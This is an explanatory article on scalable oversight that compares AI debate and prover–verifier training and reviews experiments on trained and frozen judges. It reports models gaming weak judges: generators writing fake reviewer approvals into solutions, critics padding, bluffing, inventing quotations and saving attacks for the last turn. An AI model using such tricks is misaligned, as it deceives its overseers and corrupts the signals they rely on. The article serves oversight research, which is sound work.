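# Combining AI debate with trained verifiers

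## What are debate and prover–verifier training, and what could each give the other?

Debate and prover–verifier training are two methods from scalable oversight, the study of how people, or weaker models that people trust, can check the work of more capable AI systems. In debate, two models argue over an answer before a judge, and each earns a reward for convincing the judge. In prover–verifier training, a small model, the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, while a stronger model, the prover, learns to write convincing examples of both. Both methods assume that judging an answer takes less ability than producing it.

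A small example shows how they differ. Suppose a user asks for a program that returns the second-largest distinct value in a list of numbers, and the program they get sorts the list and returns the second-to-last entry. Given 3, 5, 8, it correctly returns 5, but given 3, 8, 8, it returns 8 instead of 3. Any current model would catch this error, so the example stands in for the same kind of error somewhere in a thousand lines that the judge cannot follow. Researchers build test sets on this pattern. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) took pairs of human-written solutions to Python exercises and had a language model insert a subtle bug into one of each pair. The altered program was still valid Python but failed at least one test, and the median bug changed the original text by only seven edits.

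### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the game in five steps:

1. Two agents receive the same question.
2. Each agent states an answer. The answers may be identical.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which agent won.
5. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one agent's gain is the other's loss, and each agent learns to maximise its own chance of winning.

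The judge in the original proposal is a person, who is told something like "choose the agent who said the most useful true thing". The debate trains the agents, and afterwards a model can answer a question without debating.

In the example, Alice offers the program and claims it does what the user asked. Bob replies that the program returns 8 for the list 3, 8, 8. Alice might answer that the user's lists never contain repeated values, and Bob might then point to a repeated value in the user's own sample data. The judge now only has to check the sample data for that repeated value, which doesn't require understanding the program. In many recent experiments, only Alice proposes an answer, and Bob acts only as a critic, arguing against it.

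Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, Alice does best by writing a program in which Bob can't find a bug. Irving and colleagues hope that at every Nash equilibrium (where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone), both agents tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They write that whether the claim is true in a given setting is an empirical question.

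Their theoretical support comes from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. Let $H$ be a judge who can carry out only quick checks. If the judge answers a question $q$ unaided, the result is $H(q)$, and the method reaches only the class P, problems that a computer can solve quickly. If an agent supplies an answer $x$ for the judge to check, the method reaches NP, problems whose answers a computer can check quickly, written $\exists x.\,H(q,x)$. An opponent who may reply with $y$ gives

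$$\exists x\,\forall y.\; H(q,x,y).$$

Here $x$ can stand for Alice's program, $y$ for the test input that Bob picks, and $H$ for the judge's check of one run on that input. If Bob is good enough to pick the worst input, the judge needs to check only one run to settle a claim about every possible input. If the number of rounds can grow with the size of the question, the game can decide any problem in PSPACE, the far larger class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues treat this only as an analogy. It assumes optimal play and a judge who never gets the last small check wrong.

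They also ran a first experiment, on images of handwritten digits. Two agents saw the image and revealed six of its pixels to a judge, a small network trained beforehand to recognise digits from a few random pixels. The judge was right 59.4% of the time on random pixels and 88.9% of the time when an honest and a lying agent chose them. They deliberately kept the judge fixed during the game. They argued that training the agents and judge together would be a particularly bad test of debate, because it assumes knowledge of the truth at game time, which debate is supposed to do without. Any attempt to combine debate with a trained verifier has to address that objection.

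Debates about digits leave little room for rhetoric, but recent studies with human judges test the central claim in ordinary language, and their results are mixed. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about little-known scientific and technical developments, showed them a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and asked again. Accuracy rose from 41.3%, which is below chance, to 57.6%, which is not far above it. When weaker language models were the judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop just short of statistical significance.

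Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, gave 369 people debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most of them, one side's speeches used a manipulative style such as needless jargon, padding or fallacious reasoning. Verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, whether or not that side had named the right culprit. The researchers kept only manipulations that had already swayed at least one language model, so the figure does not measure how much everyday rhetoric matters. But it does show that judges who hear both sides can still be swayed by things that have nothing to do with the truth.

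### Turning verdicts into rewards

A useful baseline for debate is consultancy, in which a single model argues to the judge, who may ask it questions, and no opponent replies. For the program with the bug, the judge would read the code and Alice's defence of it, but the list 3, 8, 8 would come up only if the judge thought of it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that ordinary use of an AI model often has this structure, with one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, consultancy did not improve people's accuracy (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

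Researchers use reinforcement learning to train a model on a judge's verdicts. The model makes many attempts, each attempt receives a score, and training adjusts the model's weights (its internal numerical settings) to make high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. When the score comes from a judge, training needs no answer key. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a current version. One model plays both a generator, which solves a mathematics problem, and a critic, which argues that the solution is wrong. A weaker model reads the exchange and votes eight times. If six votes favour the generator, the generator receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The weaker model is a frozen judge, meaning that its weights never change while the debaters train. Kenton and colleagues had the ground truth (the known correct answers), but in debate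 training they used it only for measurement.

A reward of this kind depends on the judge's approval, and the judge can be wrong. Judge hacking means winning that approval by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right. Bob might discover that the judge rejects any program he denounces strongly enough, and then he would have no reason to look for 3, 8, 8. *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* describes a critic that learned to do almost exactly this on competition mathematics.

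### The prover–verifier game

Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, started from interactive proofs, a part of complexity theory in which a limited but trustworthy verifier deals with a powerful but untrustworthy prover. In their game the two face a yes-or-no question, for instance whether a program does what the user asked. The verifier's goal is the correct answer. The prover's goal is always "yes", whatever the truth. With $x$ the problem, $z$ the prover's message, $y$ the true answer and $p_v$ the probability that the verifier gives to an answer, training makes each player reduce its own loss:

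$$\mathcal{L}_v = \mathbb{E}\,[-\log p_v(y \mid x,z)], \qquad \mathcal{L}_p = \mathbb{E}\,[-\log p_v(\text{yes} \mid x,z)].$$

The formulas differ only in that the prover's has a fixed "yes" where the verifier's has the true answer. The two players therefore have the same goal when the program works, and the prover's message is honest help, but when the program has a bug, the message is an attempt to mislead the verifier. The verifier has to learn a way of checking that uses the help without being misled.

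A successful verifier is both complete and sound. It is complete if some prover can convince it whenever the correct answer is "yes", and sound if no prover can convince it to answer "yes" when the correct answer is "no". In the program example, a complete verifier accepts a correct version that comes with a good explanation, and a sound one rejects the buggy version however cleverly Alice explains it. Neural networks achieve neither property perfectly, so Hammond and Adam-Day's definition allows a small probability of error for each. Soundness must still hold against any prover, including provers the verifier wasn't trained against.

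The outcome depends on which player commits to a strategy first. Anil and colleagues proved that if the prover commits first, its best option is to send messages that carry no information about the answer. If the verifier commits first, before it knows which problem it will face, the stable outcomes are exactly those in which the verifier is complete and sound, because it must pick a rule that works against a prover that can adapt to it.

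They tried the idea on toy problems. In one, the verifier had to report the colour of a plus-shaped pattern hidden in a small image, but it could look at only part of the image and received coordinates from the prover. After training, they froze the verifier and let a prover keep improving against it. The verifier's "yes" answers were all still correct, whereas those of a verifier trained only with cooperative provers were all wrong on the same test. The robustness therefore came from training against a prover with an incentive to deceive.

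*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied a fuller version of the training loop to language models, using grade-school mathematics problems. The training alternates between two phases. In one, a small verifier learns from labelled examples to predict whether a solution is correct. In the other, reinforcement learning trains a larger model to play two roles, a helpful prover rewarded for correct solutions that convince the verifier and a sneaky prover rewarded for incorrect solutions that convince it. The new solutions then join the verifier's training data for the next round.

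In the program example, the sneaky prover might submit the faulty version with a comment that sorting puts the largest value last, so the entry before it must be the answer. The verifier reads the code and the comment and returns a score. A set of tests then labels the code incorrect, and the next verifier trains on this example and many others.

Kirchner and colleagues call this loop checkability training. They wanted to improve legibility, which is how easily a person or a weaker model can tell whether a solution is correct. The training made solutions more legible but less accurate, and this loss of accuracy is known as the legibility tax.

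### What each method lacks

A judge in a debate learns about 3, 8, 8 because Bob has an incentive to bring it up, but the game doesn't make the judge any better at judging. *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* notes that debate training updates only the debaters, which is why researchers usually think of the judge as fixed, and adds in a footnote that one might want to train the judge too. If a fixed judge mistakes a fierce critique for a sound one, it will keep making that mistake throughout training, and the critic will learn to exploit it.

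Unlike the judge, the verifier has trained on many solutions written to fool it. But it normally reads one solution with its author's explanation and no rebuttal. If it misses the issue of repeated values, nobody else will raise it. Kirchner and colleagues place their setup closer to consultancy than to debate because their verifier never sees both sides at the same time.

This reflects a disagreement about where protection against deception should come from. Anil and colleagues wanted training to find a method of checking that would hold up with a single prover, and they read Irving and colleagues as relying on the presence of an opponent. The two approaches can be combined, and there is some reason to do so. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found that a critic helped only in pairings where the judge treated the critic's statements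 as claims to verify, and added nothing where the judge summarised them as testimony. A judge that runs the program on 3, 8, 8 learns far more from Bob than one that only records that Bob disagrees, and training might instil the habit of running it. Prover–verifier training could also help critics, since Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a sneaky prover could supply subtly flawed work to train them on.

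A verifier learns from ground-truth labels. Tests can provide these for a short program, but often nothing can for a research plan or a long report. Kenton and colleagues point out that where correct answers exist, a developer would simply train on them and wouldn't need a model as judge. Given this and the objection that Irving and colleagues raised against joint training, a debate with a trained judge seems to need the ground-truth labels that debate was meant to replace.

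The usual answer is to train the judge on one set of questions and use it on another. Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, sketched a test of this that would train the judge and debaters on tasks with known answers, then freeze the judge, train new debaters on a new task, and check whether the judge comes to give reliably good answers there. Success would show that labels on some questions can provide supervision on others. Without that transfer, the trained judge would be of little use in the cases that matter most, where the answers aren't already known.

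### Four ways of joining them

Researchers have proposed or tried four kinds of hybrid, and have tested only some of them.

The most direct way to combine the two is to train the judge on debates. The judge reads Alice's program, Bob's list and whatever follows, gives a verdict, and learns from the known answer. Such a judge is a verifier that also reads a debate. Radhakrishnan built one for reading-comprehension questions, and *Beyond Risk Cues* (2026) describes another that learned from debates about whether online videos were scams.

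When no tests exist for a program, the verdict of a debate could also serve as the label for training a verifier. Elasky and colleagues measured how accurate such verdicts are on code and logic puzzles, and *VeRA* (2026) reports a similar check of debates that accept or reject candidate answers. Accuracy matters because a verifier trained on these labels will learn their mistakes too.

A different approach adds provers and lets the verifier cross-examine them by sending follow-up questions to a prover, or to a separate copy of it, to expose inconsistent answers. The verifier might query one prover for the program's output on 3, 8, 8, and query another, which has not seen that question, for the correct output. To hide the bug, the two would have to give matching false answers without communicating. Hammond and Adam-Day trained verifiers this way and through debate, and both methods did modestly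 better than training a verifier alone.

In the remaining hybrid, Alice would learn to write programs that a weaker model can check before she enters a debate. The debate would then start from code that clearly shows how it handles repeated values, making Bob's objection easier to confirm or dismiss. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) describes a possible component, a separate translator model that rewrites a finished solution in checkable form. Using such solutions in a debate is still only a proposal.

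## What goes wrong when debaters are trained against a judge that does not learn?

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured how much models learn to exploit a frozen judge's errors during training, with and without a critic. Two smaller projects from 2026 on similar questions had partly different results.

### Accuracy with and without a critic

A single Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model played both generator and critic, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was the frozen judge. The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students, and half were held out for evaluation. Working alone, the judge solved 66.7% of that half. The generator started slightly below that score and soon passed it, so a weaker model supervised a stronger one for most of the training.

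The researchers compared three ways of rewarding the generator. In the one-player baseline, which turns consultancy into a training method, the judge reads only the generator's solution. In debate, the judge also reads one reply from the critic before deciding. The judge votes eight times in both set-ups. The third method replaces the judge with an answer key, which gives a rough ceiling for what training with any judge could achieve.

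Accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 72.6% for the baseline, 74.7% for debate and 77.3% with the answer key. Debate therefore recovered

$$\frac{74.74-72.63}{77.30-72.63}=\frac{2.11}{4.67}\approx 0.45,$$

or about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's opinion and training on the truth. In absolute terms this is a gain of two percentage points. It rests on three baseline runs and four debate runs, and because there was only one run with the answer key, the 45% is less exact than it looks. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87%, but they add that this is overconfident, since the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

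The researchers attach more weight to what happened after the peak. The baseline's accuracy declined as training went on, while accuracy under debate levelled off. A developer with an answer key could stop the baseline at its best point, but without one nobody can see where that point is, so a method that holds its peak accuracy is much more useful. Debate took longer to reach its peak. The researchers had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep two-player training stable, and only half of each batch trained the generator's solutions.

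### Rising approval, falling discrimination

The judge's approval cannot be used to tell whether the judge is still accurate, because approval rises both when solutions improve and when they become more deceptive. Kenton and colleagues therefore compared the judge's verdicts with the answer key using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is calculated from four counts: correct solutions the judge accepts ($C_a$), correct solutions it rejects ($C_r$), wrong solutions it accepts ($W_a$) and wrong solutions it rejects ($W_r$).

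$$\text{MCC}=\frac{C_a W_r-W_a C_r}{\sqrt{(C_a+W_a)(C_a+C_r)(W_a+W_r)(C_r+W_r)}}$$

A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts have no connection with the truth scores 0.

To illustrate what the coefficient measures, suppose the generator writes 100 solutions at each of two points in training, and 70 are correct both times.

| | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions accepted | 63 of 70 | 69 of 70 |
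| Wrong solutions accepted | 6 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| All solutions accepted | 69 | 93 |
| Verdicts that are right | 87 | 75 |
| Matthews coefficient | 0.69 | 0.33 |

The early coefficient is $(63\cdot 24-6\cdot 7)/\sqrt{69\cdot 70\cdot 30\cdot 31}\approx 0.69$, and the late one is $(69\cdot 6-24\cdot 1)/\sqrt{93\cdot 70\cdot 30\cdot 7}\approx 0.33$. The reward curve looks like success because approval rises from 69 to 93, although the solutions are no better than before. The number of right verdicts falls only from 87 to 75, but a judge who accepted everything would get 70 right. The coefficient falls by about half because the judge catches only 6 of the 30 wrong solutions, down from 24.

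Kenton and colleagues define judge hacking as a fall in this coefficient during training. In the baseline, the coefficient fell steadily while the reward rose. Under debate, it stayed level for much longer, and the reward rose less.

### What the baseline learned to write

The baseline generator's most common trick was to impersonate the judge or an opponent by writing comments into its own solution as if they had already reviewed and approved it. About 90% of solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The generator also adopted an authoritative tone, relied on unproved shortcuts and sometimes declared the problem itself flawed.

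One published transcript concerns a secretary who always types the top letter from a pile. The boss delivers nine letters in order during the day, the eighth is already typed by lunch, and the task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch. The generator assumed that the ninth letter always comes first after lunch and arrived at 128. But the ninth letter might already be typed too, or might arrive later in the afternoon, and the right total is 704. Most of the generator's solution consists of imagined remarks by the critic, who finds no flaws, and by the judge, who finds the logic clean. The real judge then repeated the argument step by step and accepted it.

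The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 over the baseline runs, although its weights did not change. The solutions had changed in a way that led the judge to evaluate them more superficially.

A further experiment suggests why such tricks spread so easily. When the researchers trained on a fifth of the problems, the model with the answer key overfitted badly, doing well on its training problems but much less well on new ones. The baseline's reward fell far less with the smaller set. Kenton and colleagues' explanation is that a weakness in the judge varies little from problem to problem, whereas mathematical skill is more specific to the problem. A few problems on which the judge is easy to fool may be enough to teach a model to fool it everywhere.

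Two simpler remedies failed. Asking the judge to pick the better of two solutions led to faster hacking than in the baseline, and making the generator write in short numbered steps led to a lower peak followed by a steeper decline.

### The critic hacks the judge too

Adding an opponent removes the generator's easiest tricks, since a critic can point out that nobody has reviewed the solution yet, but it also gives a second player a reason to exploit the judge. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, the judge was biased towards length and the critic's replies kept getting longer. The critic soon won on almost every problem, and the generator's accuracy collapsed. The researchers now think judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless the rules restrict the players.

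They restricted the critic's visible reply to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty that grew with the excess, but let its private reasoning be any length. All three limits kept the game balanced enough for the generator to keep its accuracy. At 150 words, though, the critic was already more aggressive, using bold type and emphatic language, and it occasionally dominated the game.

Transcripts from the successful runs contain both sound and false criticisms. In one, the generator minimised an expression by taking the smallest value of a certain sum, and the critic explained in fewer than 100 words that the sum never reaches that value. The judge checked the claim and ruled against the generator. In another, the critic invented a contradiction in a correct solution about geometric sequences, and the judge worked through the algebra and dismissed it. Over the run, the critic settled into pointing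 out steps that the generator really had skipped and quibbling over the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real. It often conceded early on that a solution was right, but rarely did so by the end. Some critics were instructed to be an "honest broker" and confirm correct work, but the reward overrode the prompt and they ended up behaving exactly like critics instructed to attack.

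A word limit may prevent a critic from exposing a subtle flaw, because some errors take more than 150 words to explain, especially to a judge who could not have solved the problem. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this and describe less restrictive rules as essential future work. The limit also does not correct the judge, which would not need it if it preferred good arguments to long ones.

### A weaker judge and a right of reply

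The researchers tested how much depends on the judge by weakening it. They turned off its reasoning and limited its answers to under fifty words, so that it could hardly solve a problem by itself. The baseline hacked this weaker judge faster. Debate helped, but less than with the normal judge, and the critic began to make up quotations from the solution and claim that the generator had misread the question, which the researchers call "audacious bluffs".

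Letting the generator rebut the critic recovered much of the lost accuracy, bringing it close to what the normal judge had achieved with a single critique. The judge's Matthews coefficient started lower than the normal judge's but declined at a similar rate, which suggests that the rate of decline matters more for accuracy than the starting level. Preliminary runs with the normal judge showed no benefit from a rebuttal.

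The generator also began using capital letters and accusations in its rebuttals, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics once it had seen the generator's reply as well as the critic's argument. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post that accompanies the work of Elasky and colleagues, reports that removing rebuttals left the accuracy of verdicts essentially unchanged. The debaters in that test had no debate training, and the post leaves open whether rebuttals help during training. The two findings are compatible if rebuttals mainly defend against bluffing, because an untrained critic has not yet learned to bluff.

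### Better answers from a worse judge

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment mentioned earlier, in which the critic won by denouncing solutions. Kenton and colleagues discuss it as concurrent work. The set-up was similar, with a generator and critic trained together on competition mathematics against a weaker, frozen judge. The generator's accuracy rose throughout, and with the weaker of two judges it ended up between a one-player baseline and training on the answer key, as debate's supporters would hope. But the judge's verdicts became less accurate. In the longer version of the game, which gave the critic a final turn after the rebuttal, the judge's agreement with the truth dropped sharply after the first fifty steps of training because it rejected more and more correct solutions.

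The critic called both correct and incorrect solutions wrong. In the longer game, it also learned to agree with the generator at first and attack only in its final turn, when the generator could no longer reply. The same tactics worked on a stronger judge, but took longer to do so. Each curve comes from a single run, so the exact figures are weak evidence, but the transcripts show fairly clearly how the critic misled the judge.

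It seems odd that a generator should learn more mathematics from a judge who increasingly rejects correct mathematics. The invented example helps here. Suppose that a browbeaten judge accepts only 30 of the 70 correct solutions and 2 of the 30 wrong ones. Its Matthews coefficient is 0.36, about the same as the 0.33 of the over-lenient judge in the table. But the two judges give the generator very different incentives. What the generator can gain by being right is the difference between the acceptance rates for correct and wrong solutions:

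- **Good early judge:** 90% − 20% = 70 percentage points
- **Over-lenient judge:** 99% − 80% = 19 points
- **Browbeaten judge:** 43% − 7% = 36 points

Wells and colleagues' training method compares each attempt with the average of other attempts at the same problem, so a judge who is harsh on everything doesn't reduce a correct solution's advantage. The generator still gets more reward for being right, and a critic that objects to every solution gives it no easier way to do well. But when the judge is too lenient, most wrong solutions already pass, and making a solution slightly more polished may raise its reward as much as making it slightly more accurate.

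### Does the critic need training at all?

In 2026, Gould and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment studied the same game without training any models. They used best-of-N selection, in which a model produces many attempts and the researchers keep the ones the judge scores highest. This imitates the direction in which training would push a model, and it lets the researchers apply pressure to the generator and the critic separately.

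For each question they sampled 50 solutions and 50 critiques of every solution, mostly from Claude Sonnet 4.6, and in some experiments 20 rebuttals to every critique. A weaker model scored each exchange with $J(a,c)$, its probability that solution $a$ is correct after reading critique $c$. In the ideal version of the game, the generator picks the solution that best survives the critique most damaging to it:

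$$\max_a\,\min_c\; J(a,c).$$

To approximate this, the researchers first gave each solution the score it would get if the critic submitted the most damaging of $m$ critiques, then let the generator choose the highest-scoring of $n$ solutions. Setting $m=1$ leaves the critic unoptimised. Raising $n$ increases the optimisation pressure on the generator alone, and raising $m$ increases it on the critic alone.

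On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's opinion alone raised the win rate but lowered accuracy, a small-scale example of judge hacking. Adding a critic reversed this. Using the most damaging of ten critiques instead of an ordinary one made almost no difference, and the same was true for visual puzzles and formal proofs. Allowing a rebuttal helped with programs and puzzles but hurt with proofs, and optimising the rebuttal also made little difference.

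If this carried over to training, developers could leave the critic untrained and avoid most of these problems. Arcadia Alignment does not draw that conclusion, for good reasons. The main experiments covered only 28 questions. A mildly optimised critic can barely change the ranking of solutions, and a strongly optimised one makes the estimates noisy because they depend on a handful of critiques. The critics also had no private reasoning, so they often raised several false objections before a real one, by which time the judge was less likely to accept it. In a follow-up analysis, extra critiques helped considerably when the judge's scores were averaged over them, but selecting the harshest one helped only on programming problems, and only with rebuttals.

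One of their transcripts shows why. The problem asks how many steps a random walk needs, on average, to visit every point of a star-shaped network, and the generator had guessed a formula from a single sample. In a weak critique, the critic tried several small cases, found that they all seemed to fit the formula, and left the judge's score at 0.59. In a stronger one, the critic took a star with two arms of length one, claimed that the answer should be 4 where the formula gives 6, and brought the score down to zero. The formula is wrong there, but the right answer is 5, because the walk takes one step to reach the first tip and then an average of four to reach the other. The critic had found a real counterexample but miscalculated the answer, and the judge did not notice. Selecting critiques by their effect on the judge therefore rewards critics for stating a number confidently, and for getting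 it right only to the extent that the judge can tell the difference.

### Why the experiments disagree

Kenton and colleagues also tried frozen critics in preliminary debate runs, but these did no better than the baseline. They concluded that training the critic alongside the generator is essential, nearly the opposite of what Gould and colleagues found. Several differences between the experiments could explain the conflict, but nobody has varied them one at a time.

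The most important limitation is probably that best-of-N selection treats each question separately. A trained generator can find a trick that works on one problem and use it on all the others, as happened with impersonation in the baseline. A frozen critic would then face the same trick thousands of times without adapting, whereas a trained critic can learn to expose it. Selecting among 50 samples also finds only behaviour that the model already showed occasionally. The researchers at Arcadia Alignment acknowledge that their method cannot show transfer between questions, but the possible reason they give for their null result is too little pressure on the generator.

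The models' starting points differed as well. Wells and colleagues' generator had nearly mastered its problems before training began, and their stronger judge was almost perfect at recognising correct solutions. Kenton and colleagues believe this is why the team had to handicap its model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens (word fragments). When a model makes few real errors for the critic to find, abuse becomes the easiest way to win. In the DeepMind experiment, both the mathematics and the criticism had room to improve, the judge reasoned at length, and the word limit ruled out one of the critic's easier tactics. When the researchers weakened that judge, their critic began to behave much more like Wells and colleagues'.

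It also matters whether a critic must be right to win. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a generator against a critic that names a likely error, which an external validator then checks. Trained critics did better than fixed ones on both factual writing and code. This critic gains nothing by claiming an error that isn't there, so training makes it better at finding real ones. With a frozen judge, training makes a critic better at whatever persuades the judge, and how much of that is finding errors depends on how well the judge can check.

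### Does it matter if only the first answer is used?

Kenton and colleagues keep only the generator's first answer after training. The critic and any rebuttals exist to produce a good training signal. The researchers compare the critic to a defence attorney, who makes the strongest case regardless of guilt. On this view, the critic may even lie, as long as the generator improves. Gould and colleagues argue similarly that the judge's verdicts need not become more accurate, as long as they remain informative on average.

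Kenton and colleagues instructed a critic to always mislead the weakened judge by defending wrong solutions and attacking right ones. The critic kept inventing arithmetic errors throughout training, and the judge's verdicts were worse than in an ordinary debate. The generator was also instructed to answer wrongly, but it still reached about the same peak accuracy as when neither model had such instructions, because its easiest way to win was to ignore the instruction and solve the problem.

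However, this argument holds only while the judge accepts correct answers more often than incorrect ones. Learning slows as that difference shrinks, and once it disappears, nothing useful is left to learn. An answer key would reveal this in mathematics, but in the domains debate is meant for, researchers would have only the reward curve to look at. The argument also doesn't cover uses of debate after training. Kenton and colleagues suggest occasionally running the full debate on a deployed model's answers to catch bad behaviour, and others would use verdicts as labels for training a verifier. Both uses depend on the verdict being right. An earlier paper, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), is more encouraging for these uses. It reports that judges became more accurate as debaters trained to win, with no such gain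 in consultancy. However, those debaters argued for assigned answers about stories that the judge could read only in quotation, so the judge relied on them for basic facts more than a judge of mathematics would.

In the DeepMind experiment, the same weights play generator and critic, so the deployed model that writes the final answers has also had long practice in bluffing. Kenton and colleagues measured accuracy and left the effect of debate training on deception to future work.

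### Knowing the truth and getting it across

In the main experiment, the critic's reward stopped rising fairly early. To find out whether the critic had reached the limit of its ability, the researchers froze the generator and trained only the critic, this time with the answer key. In one version, the critic earned a reward for giving the correct verdict on a solution. In the other, it earned a reward when the frozen judge reached the correct verdict after reading what the critic wrote, so it had to defend good solutions as well as attack bad ones.

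The critic learned to give correct verdicts itself, and did reasonably well on new problems, but it learned only slowly to persuade the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's votes may be too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may change its initial view too rarely. Another difficulty is that their set-up asks for a verdict only on the final answer. When the critic exposes a faulty step, the answer might still be right, and the judge has to solve the problem to find out.

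In the first version, the critic gave the verdict itself, so it was in effect a verifier. The same model, trained with the same labels, made good progress in that role but poor progress when a judge that could not learn gave the verdict instead. The two reward curves are not strictly comparable because the tasks differ, but the contrast suggests that the judge fails to use much of what the debaters know. Improving the debaters cannot fully fix that. If labels are available, it may be more productive to use them to train whichever model gives the verdict.

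This is an argument for training the judge, but it does not show that doing so works. The model that learned to verify was the strong one, which nobody trusts in a real application. A small judge may be unable to learn the same thing, with or without labels. Kenton and colleagues expect debate to scale better than repeatedly updating a reward model (a model trained to score answers), because a more capable critic gives the judge more help, while an updated reward model has only its own ability. A judge trained on debates would have both the critic's help and the labels, and would have to learn when to believe the critic.

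## How is a judge trained on debates, and how much does it gain?

*Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (Bowman, 2023), a few slides by researchers at Anthropic and New York University, sketches a design in which the judge learns alongside the debaters. Two debaters who know more or reason better than the judge argue for the two possible answers to a question. The judge gets feedback on whether its verdicts are correct for questions whose answers the researchers already know. The debaters learn from the judge's confidence in their answers. The judge should be able to check the evidence in the arguments, and it may decline to give a confident verdict if neither side makes a good case.

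Some earlier versions of debate narrowed each dispute to one small claim for the judge to check. The Anthropic–NYU agenda, which Radhakrishnan quotes in his *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, has the judge read the whole exchange instead. The rules of good argument emerge as the debaters learn what convinces the judge and the judge learns which arguments deserve belief. The designers expected this to be less brittle, but they accepted that some questions would take an extreme amount of effort to settle and others would perhaps be impossible. The judge is a person in Bowman's slides but a language model in the training experiments.

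### The training loop

One round of training goes as follows:

1. The researchers draw a question with two candidate answers, A and B, and a known correct answer.
2. The debater model writes an argument for each answer.
3. The judge reads the question and both arguments and gives each answer a logit, a raw score that converts into a probability.
4. Each argument earns a reward according to how far the judge prefers its side.
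5. The judge trains to predict the known answer from the same text.

Let $q$ be the question, $t$ the transcript, $y$ the correct answer, and $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ the judge's logits. The judge's probability for A, its loss and the two rewards are

$$p(A\mid q,t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\ell_A-\ell_B)}},\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{judge}}=-\log p(y\mid q,t),$$

$$r_A=\ell_A-\ell_B,\qquad r_B=\ell_B-\ell_A.$$

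The correct answer $y$ appears only in the judge's loss. The debaters' rewards depend only on the judge's preference, so $y$ can affect them only through the judge's training.

In the example of the program that should return the second-largest distinct value, Alice argues for answer A, that the program works, and Bob argues for answer B, that it has a bug. Alice writes fluently, while Bob gives the list 3, 8, 8 as a counterexample in one dry sentence. Suppose the judge gives A a logit of 1.2 and B a logit of 0.4. Its probability for A is then 0.69, so Alice's argument gets a reward of 0.8 and Bob's gets −0.8, although Bob is right. If the judge were frozen, training would favour fluent defences of bad programs. But this judge is also trained. Its loss is $-\log 0.31\approx 1.17$, and the update raises the score of arguments like Bob's. If it later gives a similar pair logits of 0.5 and 0.9,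 its probability for B is 0.60 and its loss is 0.51. The argument like Bob's then gets a reward of 0.4, and the one like Alice's gets −0.4.

The logit difference has no upper limit, so a debater who is already winning can still gain a lot by making the judge more certain. Raising the judge's confidence from 50% to 90% adds 2.2 to the reward, and raising it from 90% to 99% adds another 2.4. If the reward is the confidence itself, those steps add 0.40 and 0.09. Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained debaters on each reward, and those trained on confidence won 58% of their debates against those trained on the logit difference.

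### Training the judge and the debaters together

Radhakrishnan ran this loop with fine-tuned versions of Claude 2. The questions came from QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long passages, mostly written to require reading the whole text. Only the debater could read the passage. Each side wrote a single argument without seeing the other's, because models in earlier attempts at Anthropic had failed to engage with their opponents. Radhakrishnan used 1,586 questions for training and 500 for testing.

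A judge trained on labels might just learn what correct answers in this data set tend to look like. To rule that out, Radhakrishnan trained a second, "blind" judge on the same labels and showed it only the question and the two answers.

| Training step | Judge that reads debates | Blind judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

Training did not help the blind judge on new questions, so the judge that saw the arguments must have become better at evaluating them. Its lead over the blind judge grew from 5.9 points to 10.7. But with 500 questions, chance could easily move any of these figures by two points, and Radhakrishnan gives no margins of error.

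Training the judge also seems to have stopped one kind of judge hacking. In early runs with an untrained judge, the debater learned to defend wrong answers by saying that the other choice might look right at first glance, but that its own had better support on closer inspection. This persuaded the judge, and the debater used it every time. Radhakrishnan reports in a comment that the problem disappeared once the judge was trained in parallel. This makes sense because a judge trained on the correct answers can learn that a phrase used only for wrong answers is a warning sign, which gives the debater a reason to drop it. He did not measure the effect, and he expected that judge hacking would still need monitoring.

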